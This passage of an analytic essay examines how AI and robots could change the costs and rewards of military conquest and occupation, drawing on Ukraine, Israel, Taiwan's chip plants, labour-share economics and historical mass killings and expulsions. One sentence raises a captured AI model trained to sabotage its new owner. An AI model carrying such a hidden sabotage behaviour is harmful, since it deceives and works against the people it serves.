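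Some robots have taken over work that infantry used to do. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with dozens of ground and air robots and no soldiers on the battlefield, and held the ground it took (Severini 2026, *War by Other Means*). One robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days, needing service every two days (Amir 2026, *Not 300 but almost*). North of Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, adds that the use of ground robots to hold and retake positions sped up over the six months to September 2026.

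Armed robots do not always win. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 of them at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

People steered most of these machines from a distance, so the robots saved lives more than labour. Radio jamming is also a problem, and Severini notes that both armies now control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which limit their range. In November 2026, a Ukrainian robot drove almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, a step towards saving substantial labour. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to make a 3D map, and the crew, freed from steering, watched for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

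Mapping a route in advance is slow on a moving front, but it would suit an occupation, where patrols drive the same streets every day. However, a robot's operator at the front can assume that anyone approaching from the Russian side is an enemy, while nearly everyone a patrol meets is a civilian. Civilians can also stop an unarmed machine quite easily. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, crowds set fire to several driverless Waymo taxis, and the company suspended service in part of the city. An occupier could arm its robots, but if they shot at everyone who blocked the road, it would soon face a larger rebellion.

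In 2022 Israel installed remote-controlled guns for crowd control in Hebron and above a West Bank refugee camp. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps to aim them, and a soldier decides when to fire. Gartzke mentions Israel's remote-controlled border patrols as an early sign of automated occupation. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters used small drones and snipers to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border, then broke through the fence in dozens of places. Too few soldiers were nearby to stop them. Automated guards may work well for years against ordinary threats and then fail all at once, so an occupier would still need to keep troops in reserve.

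A patrol robot can be cheap. In 2023 New York's police leased one for about 9 dollars an hour to patrol a subway station. Keeping an American soldier in Afghanistan cost around a million dollars a year, or about 114 dollars for every hour of the day and night. But the robot could not use stairs, and it saved no labour because an officer had to go with it. The police retired it within months. Robots have improved since then, but Stanford researchers report that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, so a robot that can patrol a street may not be able to search the houses on it.

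An occupier that replaces local policemen with rented software may come to depend on its suppliers instead, a risk the purchase price also leaves out. Severini describes how SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the satellite subscription for American drones during the Iran war, and the cost of each drone doubled. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

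### Arresting and punishing

Armed robots can threaten or kill someone, but they can't yet reliably handcuff a person who struggles, or search a flat for a hidden rifle. But they can take prisoners who cooperate. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots and followed them to Ukrainian lines. In the terms of the mugging example, this is coercion, because the prisoner chooses to walk. An occupier could send a suspect a message ordering him to report to a police station, and threaten to punish his family if he ran. This would work on many people, but probably not on the most determined, whom an occupier most wants to catch.

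Punishments that take something away are the easiest to automate. If people need the occupier's permission to work, travel, use a bank account or see a doctor, a clerk or a computer can withdraw it in seconds. Russia's passport rules work partly this way. Liberman's machinist went to work for fear of losing his ration card, and a digital card would be easier to cancel and harder to forge. These punishments have less effect on people who need less of what the occupier controls, such as villagers who grow their own food.

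Prisons still need many staff. By outside estimates, China detained a million or more of Xinjiang's roughly 13 million Muslims. The same share of a country of 30 million would be about 2.3 million prisoners. The occupier would need 460,000 guards at one for every five prisoners, which is more than three-quarters of the 600,000 troops and police that the standard ratio gives for the whole occupation. Cameras and automatic doors would reduce that number, but someone would still have to feed the prisoners, treat the sick and stop fights. An occupier that wants to save labour would do better to detain few people, and it needs accurate information to do that.

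### How much labour machines might save

The following figures are invented to show how the tasks that machines cannot do would limit the savings. They start from the standard ratio of 20 troops and police per 1,000 inhabitants.

| Task | People per 1,000 without automation | Share that machines take over | People per 1,000 with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols and guard posts | 10 | 80% | 2 |
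| Checkpoints and identification | 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Intelligence | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Arrests, searches and prisons | 3 | none | 3 |
| Command, supply and repair | 2 | none, and the robots need more repair | 3 |
| Total | 20 | | 9.6 |

In a country of 30 million, the force would fall from 600,000 to 288,000. With a third of the army abroad at any time, the occupier would need a total of 864,000 soldiers instead of 1.8 million. It could need fewer if some operators worked from their own country, since they would not have to rotate. If surveillance doubled the number of arrests, as it might in a place like Xinjiang, the force would rise from 288,000 to 378,000. Even if machines did all the patrolling, identification and intelligence work, arrests and support would take 6 people per 1,000 residents, or 180,000.

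The savings would be large, but the occupier would still have to pay for the robots and would still need many people. Their work would be the most dangerous and the most likely to provoke hatred, which occupiers have usually tried to leave to local police.

### Destroying and governing

Machines have sped up destruction much more than policing. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the United States used Maven, a system that analyses satellite images and identifies targets. American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to Vision of Humanity, and Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, a pace at which one analyst could review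 the whole list in about five working weeks.

These numbers don't measure what it would cost the United States to rule Iran or Israel to rule Gaza. An air force needs to know where a building is and whether an enemy uses it, while a government needs to know who owns it, what the owners earn and whether they will pay their taxes next year. The government also needs most of them to go on living there peacefully. Arendt's exception for robot soldiers concerned the power to attack, and the Iran war is evidence that AI has greatly increased that power.

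Mistakes also have different consequences for an occupier than for an air force. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, among other causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. An air force can leave after such a mistake, but an occupier would have to keep policing the town and ask the children's relatives for information.

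AI may help an occupier more with office work than with policing the streets. Language models can already do much of the paperwork that Germany left to French officials, and in the local language. A conqueror with good records could therefore manage with fewer local clerks, and would be less vulnerable if they all resigned, as Denmark's cabinet did in 1943. The software would still need accurate information about harvests, incomes and repairs. Digital payments and sensors can supply some of it, but a farmer who sells some of his grain for cash and hides the rest would be almost as hard to tax as in 1943.

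## What is worth seizing when machines do the work

A farmer can hide grain from the tax collector because he harvests it. If the conqueror's machines worked his land, the conqueror would have the whole harvest and no reason to tax him. In the conqueror's calculation, automated production therefore changes V, the value taken, whereas automated policing mainly reduces O, the occupation cost.

*AGI and war*, the LessWrong essay that imagines the United States overrunning Mexico, holds that trade beats war today because human work is valuable and hard to steal. It argues in three steps that AGI would reverse this:

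1. Once AGI can do any job, human work is worth no more than the cost of running the AGI.
2. People then get all their income from property, which is easy to steal.
3. The winner of a war can take the property and trade with copies of its own AGI as it used to trade with the people, so it loses little by destroying a trading partner.

Economists have studied the claims about wages and income closely. The essay offers much less support for its claim that property is easy to steal.

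### How much income comes from work now

American workers still receive a little over half of what businesses produce, but their share is falling. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960. In the third quarter it was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

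By another measure, workers' share of US income has already dropped below half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, and adds that 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. This measure excludes the earnings of the self-employed, which lowers it.

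AI explains at most a small part of the long decline so far. The Bahraini news site GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI.

These shares understate how much an invader depends on workers today. The other half of income goes mainly to the owners of factories, offices, software and land, most of which would earn very little if the staff stayed at home. An invader that seized all the property in a country but lost all the workers would get less than half of its output. The value of conquest therefore depends on how much the country would still produce if its people stopped working.

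### Wages and income shares under full automation

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes an economy with AGI by a simple production function:

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings, L is human labour, and M is the computers and robots that can do any job a person can. The function therefore adds L and M.

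A numerical example needs a definite form, and for the question of conquest it also needs natural resources, R. With invented but plausible exponents, the function could be:

Y = A × K^0.3 × (L + M)^0.6 × R^0.1

In a competitive market the exponents are also the income shares. Before automation M is zero, so people get 60 per cent of income, capital 30 and natural resources 10. Suppose machines then do nineteen times as much work as people, other capital also grows twentyfold, and natural resources do not grow. People now do a twentieth of the work, so they get a twentieth of the 60 per cent, or 3 per cent of income.

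The last column of the table assumes that machines and capital are poor substitutes for natural resources (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1).

| | Before automation | After, resources easier to replace | After, resources harder to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,480 | 690 |
| Share going to people's work | 60% | 3% | 1% |
| Share going to machines' work | 0% | 57% | 20% |
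| Share going to other capital | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Share going to natural resources | 10% | 10% | 69% |
| Total wages | 60 | 44 | 7 |
| Output lost if people stop working | 100% | 3% | 1% |

The last row matters most to a conqueror. Before automation, people earn 60 per cent of income but can stop all production by striking, because in this model capital and land produce nothing without labour. After automation, a general strike would deprive the occupier of only 1 to 3 per cent of output.

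In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a more general version of this result. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Growing food, producing energy, moving goods and policing are probably bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing power grows, machines eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck, though people may go on working beside them. Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, whereas before it was more like the product. If people left, the economy would lose only their contribution.

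His account of wages is a more precise version of the essay's first step. If the computers needed to do an accountant's work could earn 30,000 dollars a year elsewhere, no employer will pay the accountant more than that. Wages therefore stay positive but stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

This could take a long time even after machines can do every job. Restrepo caps labour's share at humans' share of all computing power, counting brains as computers. He puts a brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, using a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers, so computer capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold before the cap fell to 50 per cent. But estimates for the brain are very rough, and software may need far fewer operations than a brain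 to do the same job.

The essay also says that human work will become cheap, but that is less certain than the fall in its share. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But they would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machines' owners for them. In the table, total wages fall from 60 to 44 because natural resources stay fixed. If resources had also grown twentyfold, wages would have stayed at 60. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

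The two automated columns differ mostly in what happens to natural resources, and economists do not know which is closer to the truth. In a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that land was the most important factor of production before industrialisation. It could be again if factories can build more machines but nobody can make more land. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a blog post about inequality, points out that if production also needs land, each additional machine adds less to output, so owners of machines cannot take an ever larger share of income.

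### Land, minerals and energy

Whether property is easy to steal depends on the property. A conqueror gains from seizing an asset only if the asset still works after the war, and should value it at no more than the cost of building, copying or buying an equivalent.

Land passes both tests better than anything else, since nobody can move or copy it. An army can still make it dangerous to use. In 2023 Ukraine estimated that mines and other explosives might contaminate about 174,000 square kilometres, more than a quarter of the country. Machines may also be able to run on land too poor for people. Solar farms and data centres can stand in deserts, and many large countries already have empty ones. The LessWrong essay predicts that the best sites will be on the sea floor, because it has ores, cold water and geothermal heat. More than half of the sea floor lies outside any country's jurisdiction,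 so states could claim sites there without conquering anyone, although they might fight each other over them.

An ore deposit also survives a war, but deep mines flood when their pumps stop, as many coal mines in eastern Ukraine did after fighting began there in 2014. The ore may also need refining. China does about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth refining, so another country that seized a rare-earth mine might have to send the ore to China or build a refining industry at home. For a conqueror that already has the refineries, ore is one of the better things to seize because no factory can make more of it, though recycling and substitute materials limit its value over time.

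Energy is harder to generalise about. Oil and gas deposits survive a war, but wells can burn for months, as they did in Kuwait until November 1991. Power stations are more fragile. Russia captured Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, mostly intact in March 2022, but by September all six reactors had stopped supplying electricity, and they supplied none for at least the next three years. If solar panels become the main source of power, a country with enough sunny land could probably build its own for less than an invasion would cost.

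### Robots, data centres and model weights

Captured robots and data centres would be worth at most what it costs the conqueror to build its own, plus the value of having them sooner. Automated factories would lower that limit by making machines cheaper to build. Having the machines sooner could be worth a great deal in a race where a few months matter. But computer chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so a captured data centre would lose value faster than a captured mine.

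Conquerors may be unable to use the modern machines they seize, because the owners can lock them. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, CNN reported. They shipped some of it more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya, where they found that the dealer had locked the machines remotely. They could still sell the parts, and they were reportedly looking for somebody to break the locks. A worker robot would contain much more software than a combine harvester and would probably be at least as easy to lock.

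A thief can copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, without an invasion. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. An invader, by contrast, may arrive to find that the owner has deleted the model. A state strong enough to conquer an AI power would usually have a comparable model already. Even if it wanted the captured one, it would have to make sure that the losing side had not trained the model to sabotage its new owner.

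### The chip plants of Taiwan

Governments have thought harder about the capture of chip plants than of any other asset. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims. To print the smallest features on a chip, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine is the size of a bus and costs more than 200 million euros.

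In 2024 unnamed officials and other insiders described plans to disable these machines if China invaded. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* reports that ASML assured the Dutch government it could shut them down remotely, and that the Netherlands simulated an invasion to assess the risk. According to TNW (2024), the shutdown could come through the software updates the machines need during maintenance. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would make its factories inoperable.

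ASML and TSMC declined to comment on the plans, and both Taiwan and its supporters have an interest in China believing the plans exist. Conquest could still be unprofitable without a secret switch. The Bangkok Post's sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. The machines also need many technicians, who would probably leave Taiwan in an invasion, according to *ASML* in the trade publication Evertiq.

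AI might replace the technicians, and perhaps the engineers who run the plant, but replacing a worn-out mirror in a chipmaking machine would still require a factory able to make one. A conqueror that could manufacture such parts would already have much of what it needed to build its own chipmaking machines, so it would need Taiwan's less. Chipmaking is an extreme case of the dispersed production that Brooks described.

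Stealing the knowledge could be much cheaper than invading. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, recounts that ASML accused an engineer of taking its trade secrets to China. TSMC feared similar theft when it opened a plant in Nanjing, China, so it kept its most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sent it to Nanjing only when needed, in a form that became useless after one use. These precautions would also limit what an army could learn by capturing the plant.

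### When the loser destroys the prize

A losing side can blow up a plant, delete its software or have a foreign supplier switch it off, but it may not want to. Taiwan would need its chip industry after a war, whoever won, and its government might prefer to hand over a working plant in return for better terms. An ally may be more willing to destroy it. Kumar describes how the British navy attacked the French fleet near Oran in July 1940 to keep it from Germany, and how an article in a US Army journal proposed bombing TSMC's plants for the same reason. Owners do sometimes destroy their own assets, as French crews did at Toulon in November 1942, when they sank more than 70 ships that German troops had come to seize.

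Remote disabling makes this kind of denial easier because the owner can reverse it. A government that would hesitate to blow up its power grid might be willing to lock the control software and keep the keys abroad, as Ukraine kept its state records abroad. If the invader left, the government could unlock the grid. Foreign suppliers also risk less, because an occupier in Taiwan cannot arrest an engineer at ASML's headquarters in the Netherlands.

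A conqueror that needs a password to run captured equipment has to make someone reveal it. One with better AI might instead break the security or write new control software, but nobody knows how often that would work. Demolished equipment is harder to restore than locked equipment, but the conqueror could bring in its own machines.

Natural resources limit how much denial can achieve. If the loser wrecks every machine, plant and computer in the country and the conqueror replaces them at full cost, the conqueror gains only the income from natural resources. In the table, that income is 10 per cent of output if other things can replace resources fairly easily and 69 per cent if they can't. Denial would therefore make conquest unattractive for most purposes in the first case but leave it attractive in the second, provided the resources themselves survive.

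Denial fails for another reason if the conqueror mainly wants to weaken a rival. China might accept the loss of TSMC's plants if the United States lost its supply of chips too. But China could also achieve this by bombing the plants, so this goal gives it little reason to occupy Taiwan.

Another objection to the essay is that seizing others' property could endanger the conqueror's own. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to depend on the property system, and would not rob people because this would undermine it. They might also fear becoming the next victims. The argument is plausible for AIs living under one set of laws, but states have often taken foreigners' property while protecting their own citizens', and their domestic markets carried on.

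### When machines do only part of the work

The case for conquest is much weaker in a half-automated economy, because the remaining human work can hold up everything else. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds one change to Restrepo's model: machines can do all the thinking, but some essential physical job still needs people. Output is then

Y = A × (cognitive work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β

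Labour's share of income stays at β however much computing power grows. If β is 0.2, people get 20 per cent of income, but a strike by physical workers would still stop all production. Labour's share can therefore be much lower without making workers any less necessary to an occupier.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and labour's share of income, defined more broadly than in the official measure, falls from 60 to 45 per cent. In that scenario, wages in office, sales, professional and management jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher.

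An invader in that scenario could do without many clerks and engineers, but it would depend more than before on electricians, builders and repair crews. These workers would be scarce at home too, so sending its own would be expensive. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would make the invader less dependent on them.

The path to full automation also matters. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh show that automation can greatly change wages and output before it reaches every task. Restrepo considers two extremes. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise. If computing power is plentiful but software lags, each breakthrough can suddenly eliminate a type of job, while people whose work machines cannot yet do earn large premiums. Under occupation, those people would have considerable bargaining power,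 but would lose much of it once software could do the last of their tasks.

A conqueror could also import the workers it still needs. Suppose a country of 30 million has 15 million workers, and machines can replace all but 5 per cent of them. To fill the remaining jobs with its own people, the conqueror would have to send 750,000, more than the 600,000 troops and police that the standard ratio gives for holding the country. It could instead hire foreigners, as the Gulf states do, or pay local workers well enough to stay, though it would then be trading for their labour.

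Some work may always need people, but that would not necessarily protect the conquered. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion and argues that people will remain necessary to set goals for AI systems, check their work and take responsibility for it. But a conqueror could give those jobs to its own citizens, many of whom could work from home. Conquered people keep their bargaining power mainly where the work must be done on site, needs many workers or depends on local knowledge.

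Conquerors will probably stop needing local people much earlier for some kinds of wealth than for others. An oil field already needs few local people, and an automated mine needs even fewer. A city's wealth still depends on the people who keep its buildings, pipes and hospitals running. An invader that expected robots to take over that work in ten years would have to pay or coerce those people until then.

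## What happens to people whose work the conqueror does not need

Conquerors have sometimes spared people because they wanted their labor. Once robots could keep a city running, its people would lose that protection as well as their bargaining power. A conqueror that wants only land or minerals may still govern the inhabitants, but it could also neglect, expel or kill them.

The German army captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941. Germany expected a short war and had little use for them, and by February 1942 about two million had died, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. As the war continued and German industry ran short of workers, the army fed its prisoners somewhat better so that they could work, and the death rate fell. More than a million others still died before the war ended.

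Conquerors have often killed people even when they needed their labour. In 1904 the governor of German South West Africa, now Namibia, opposed exterminating the rebellious Herero, partly because the colony needed them as herdsmen and labourers. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert anyway and ordered his troops to shoot those who remained. The German government withdrew the order after about two months and put the survivors to forced labour, but probably more than half of the Herero died. In occupied Poland, the Łódź ghetto outlasted every other large ghetto, probably because its workshops supplied the German army. But in August 1944 Germany deported most of the roughly 70,000 people still there to Auschwitz.

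### Conquest for people and conquest for land

Where land is plentiful and people are scarce, a conqueror has more reason to capture people than territory. In 1750 Africa had about a fifth of the world's land but between 6 and 11 per cent of its population. A ruler who demanded too much could lose whole villages, since people could often settle elsewhere. Sharman (2023), in *Something New out of Africa*, explains that African rulers therefore cared more about controlling people than territory. Reid, in *Warfare in early modern Africa, c. 1450–c. 1850*, also lists increasing the population as a common aim of the continent's wars.

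Captives could farm, fight and have children for the victor. *Slavery and the Early State in Africa* argues that new rulers could also rely on slaves more than on relatives or clients, because slaves had no power of their own and could not compete for the throne. But being useful protected captives' lives much better than their freedom, and it did not protect everyone. Raiders often killed adult men, who were hard to hold, and kept the women and children. Captives could also be worth more abroad than at home. Atlantic slave ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa, many of them sold by rulers who might otherwise have kept them.

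California as a whole stopped depending on Native labour within a few years. Spanish missions and Mexican ranches had relied on Native workers, though they treated them harshly and disease killed huge numbers of them. The gold rush that began in 1848 made the land more valuable and brought in hundreds of thousands of newcomers who could do the work themselves. Some settlers still wanted Native labour, and a state law of 1850 helped them obtain it by force. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but by his count soldiers, militias and vigilantes killed more than 9,000 people.

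In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe points out that American slave owners grew richer when the people they enslaved had children, while a growing Native population made it harder for settlers to get land. In the 1830s the United States expelled the Cherokee, the Creek and other nations from the South-East, and cotton planters moved in. The planters brought enslaved workers, so they did not need the labour of the people expelled, just as a conqueror with robots would not need the labour of the conquered.

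### A model of mass killing

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models this choice mathematically for a country with two groups. The country's income comes partly from natural resources and partly from work. The group in power decides whether to kill members of the other group. Killing leaves fewer people to share the resource income, but it also eliminates what the victims would have produced.

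A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Let *n* be the size of the ruling group and *m* the size of the other group. The country shares its resource income *R* equally per head, and the rulers take an amount *e* each year from the work of each member of the other group. The rulers then receive

R × n/(n + m) + e × m

If the other group shrinks by one person, the rulers gain about R × n/(n + m)² and lose *e*, where R is resource income, n and m are the sizes of the rulers' group and the other group, and *e* is what the rulers take from each person's work. With 10 million people in each group and a resource income of 40 billion dollars a year, the gain is 1,000 dollars a year. Rulers who take 1,500 dollars a year from each person's work would lose money by killing anyone. If resource income doubled, the gain would rise to 2,000 dollars and exceed the loss.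 The gain would also exceed the loss if machines reduced the value of each person's work to the rulers to 500 dollars.

Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killing is most likely where resource income is high, labour is unproductive, society is polarised and institutions limit how unequally the rulers can share the resource income. Polarisation matters partly because a large rival group has a claim to a large share. Institutions matter because rulers who can already keep all the income gain none by killing a minority, but where a rule guarantees the minority a share, killing its members would leave more for the rulers.

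The evidence supports the prediction about resources. Esteban and colleagues compared countries, and separately ethnic groups, and found that oil, gas and diamonds made mass killing more likely. But resource money also pays for armies and frees rulers from depending on taxpayers, and either could produce the same pattern. Mass killings are rare, which further limits what statistics can show. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff counted 126 internal wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder.

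Rebel armies provide related evidence. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that rebels who depend on villagers treat them better than rebels with outside money do. Uganda's National Resistance Army had little money, relied on villagers for food and was fairly disciplined. Renamo in Mozambique, backed by Rhodesia and then South Africa, terrorised civilians. Weinstein attributes the difference mainly to recruitment, because money attracts opportunists. The comparison therefore does not prove that Renamo's leaders calculated what each villager was worth.

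Full automation could raise resource income while making human work less valuable. In the earlier example, resource income rises from 10 to about 476 if resources are hard to replace, while wages collapse. A ruling group that had to share that income would gain far more than before by excluding others.

However, the model describes groups that share a country. A foreign conqueror that owes the inhabitants nothing can keep the resource income without killing them. Its motives for removing them would be to take the land they occupy and to avoid the cost of controlling them.

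### Governing, neglecting or expelling

Suppose each soldier or policeman costs a conqueror 100,000 dollars a year. At the standard ratio of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, policing costs 2,000 dollars per inhabitant. If the conqueror extracts 3,000 dollars per inhabitant, it makes a profit of 1,000. If automated production then reduces what it can extract from people's work to 300, it loses 1,700 a year on each inhabitant and would save money if they left. But automated policing might reduce the cost of policing to 500 and the loss to 200. It would therefore weaken the incentive to remove people, although it would also make removing them easier.

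The conqueror could save more by guarding only the mines and ports and leaving everyone else to fend for themselves. Neglect can also be deadly if the conqueror has taken the farmland or cut off the power. One commenter on the forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks robots could secure the mines without the population's support. Another replies that no practical number of robots could hold them against a truly hostile population unless the conqueror was willing to kill or displace the inhabitants.

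The people of the Niger Delta got little of Nigeria's oil money, and militants there blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers until, by 2009, they had cut the country's output by a quarter or more. The government then offered an amnesty and paid monthly stipends to nearly 30,000 people, and output recovered. It paid them because they could do damage, not because anyone needed their labour. If robots and surveillance could prevent the damage, that source of bargaining power would shrink too.

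Expelling people saves the conqueror the cost of governing them and leaves neighbouring countries to house the refugees. In September 2023, Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh after a blockade of about nine months. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled within about a week. Azerbaijan said they were free to stay, while Armenia called the exodus ethnic cleansing. Azerbaijan did not need their work because its economy depends largely on oil and gas. Expulsion does not always end the conqueror's expenses, since expelled people can form an army in exile or persuade another state to fight for their return.

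### Other restraints

Gartzke gives a reason to expect less depopulation. Victors have expelled and murdered people partly to stop a beaten enemy from raising another army. If military power came from automated factories, the victor could capture or destroy the factories and leave the people alone. That would remove a military motive for killing and expulsion, but the victor might still want the land. The argument also depends on military production staying in factories, and Ukrainian volunteers have assembled attack drones at home.

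Gartzke expects automation to put civilians in more danger during the war itself, for the same reason that resisters might attack an occupier's civilians: losing machines may not hurt a country enough to make it give in. He compares this with the Second World War, when Britain and the United States hoped that bombers would spare them the losses of trench warfare and ended up bombing cities.

Conscience has restrained some soldiers, and *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* warns that robots may obey orders that people would refuse. But soldiers and policemen have carried out many orders to kill civilians. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen that massacred the Jews of Józefów in 1942. Before the shooting, their commander let men who did not feel up to it step out. About a dozen did, and others dropped out during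 the shooting, but most took part. Using robots would therefore remove a restraint that has often failed, but it would also make mass refusal impossible.

International law forbids genocide and the deportation of people from occupied territory, but enforcement depends largely on other states. In the spring of 1999, Serbian forces drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, most of them after NATO began bombing Serbia to protect them. Serbia withdrew after 78 days of bombing, and most of the refugees went home within weeks. Nobody used force to return the Armenians to Nagorno-Karabakh. A conqueror with nuclear weapons or advanced AI would be more dangerous to confront than Serbia was, so outsiders might do little more than impose sanctions.

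Threats to intervene can also have unintended effects. Morelli (2016), in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, argues that judging such threats, or minimum standards for treating a defeated minority, requires considering a country's economy and social divisions. For example, a promise of rescue may encourage a weak group to rebel, and the government may attack it before help arrives. Minimum standards make each survivor more expensive, which may give a government that does not want the minority more reason to kill them. The standards may still save lives where labour is valuable or where outsiders can punish killing as well as neglect.

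The most hopeful restraint is that a rich economy could support people cheaply. In the example of full automation, paying people their former wages would take about 9 per cent of output if resources are hard to replace and 4 per cent if they are easier to replace. A conqueror might well pay this to avoid rebellion or sanctions, or even out of mild compassion. But people also need land, water and energy, which would be most expensive in the economy where resources are hard to replace. Support would also last only as long as the conqueror chose to pay.

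### Rulers and their own citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about citizens at home. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and share power with them. The paper notes, as Arendt did, that even dictators rely on people to enforce their rule. If AI did this work and taxes on AI profits paid for the state, rulers would have less reason to listen to citizens. Redistribution could keep people comfortable, but it would make them dependent on the state for income. Gartzke likewise expects that machines able to control a foreign population cheaply could also repress people at home.

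Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. These states have often been less accountable to their people, but many have not left them poor. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, though it hardly needs their taxes. It has treated foreign residents quite differently. About 400,000 Palestinians lived there before Iraq invaded in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and civil servants. Roughly half left during the Iraqi occupation. Afterwards Kuwait, angry that the Palestinian leadership had sided with Iraq, forced out most of the rest and hired other foreigners. A conquered people's position would probably start out closer to the Palestinians' than to Kuwaiti citizens'.

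## Which costs of conquest automation would leave in place

A conqueror that doesn't need local workers must still defeat an army and then protect itself from the losers and their allies. The costs of fighting, punishment and lost trade depend mostly on defenders and outsiders, who can also use AI. A conqueror that relies on machines must also keep control of them.

### Invading a defender that has cheap machines

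Russia's war in Ukraine is the best evidence on an invader's losses when both sides have cheap drones. According to Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera report, Ukraine estimated that a record 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put Russia's net gain that month at less than 20 square kilometres. If both estimates are right, Russia suffered more than 3,400 casualties for each square kilometre it gained.

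Russia may even have lost ground. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Ukraine retook 88 square kilometres in November, Russia's fourth month of net losses in 2026. The institute's total appears to include places that Russian soldiers had slipped into but did not control, which may explain the difference. Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, reports that in October Ukraine estimated Russian casualties at 54,400 and the institute judged that Russia had lost more territory than it gained for the second month running.

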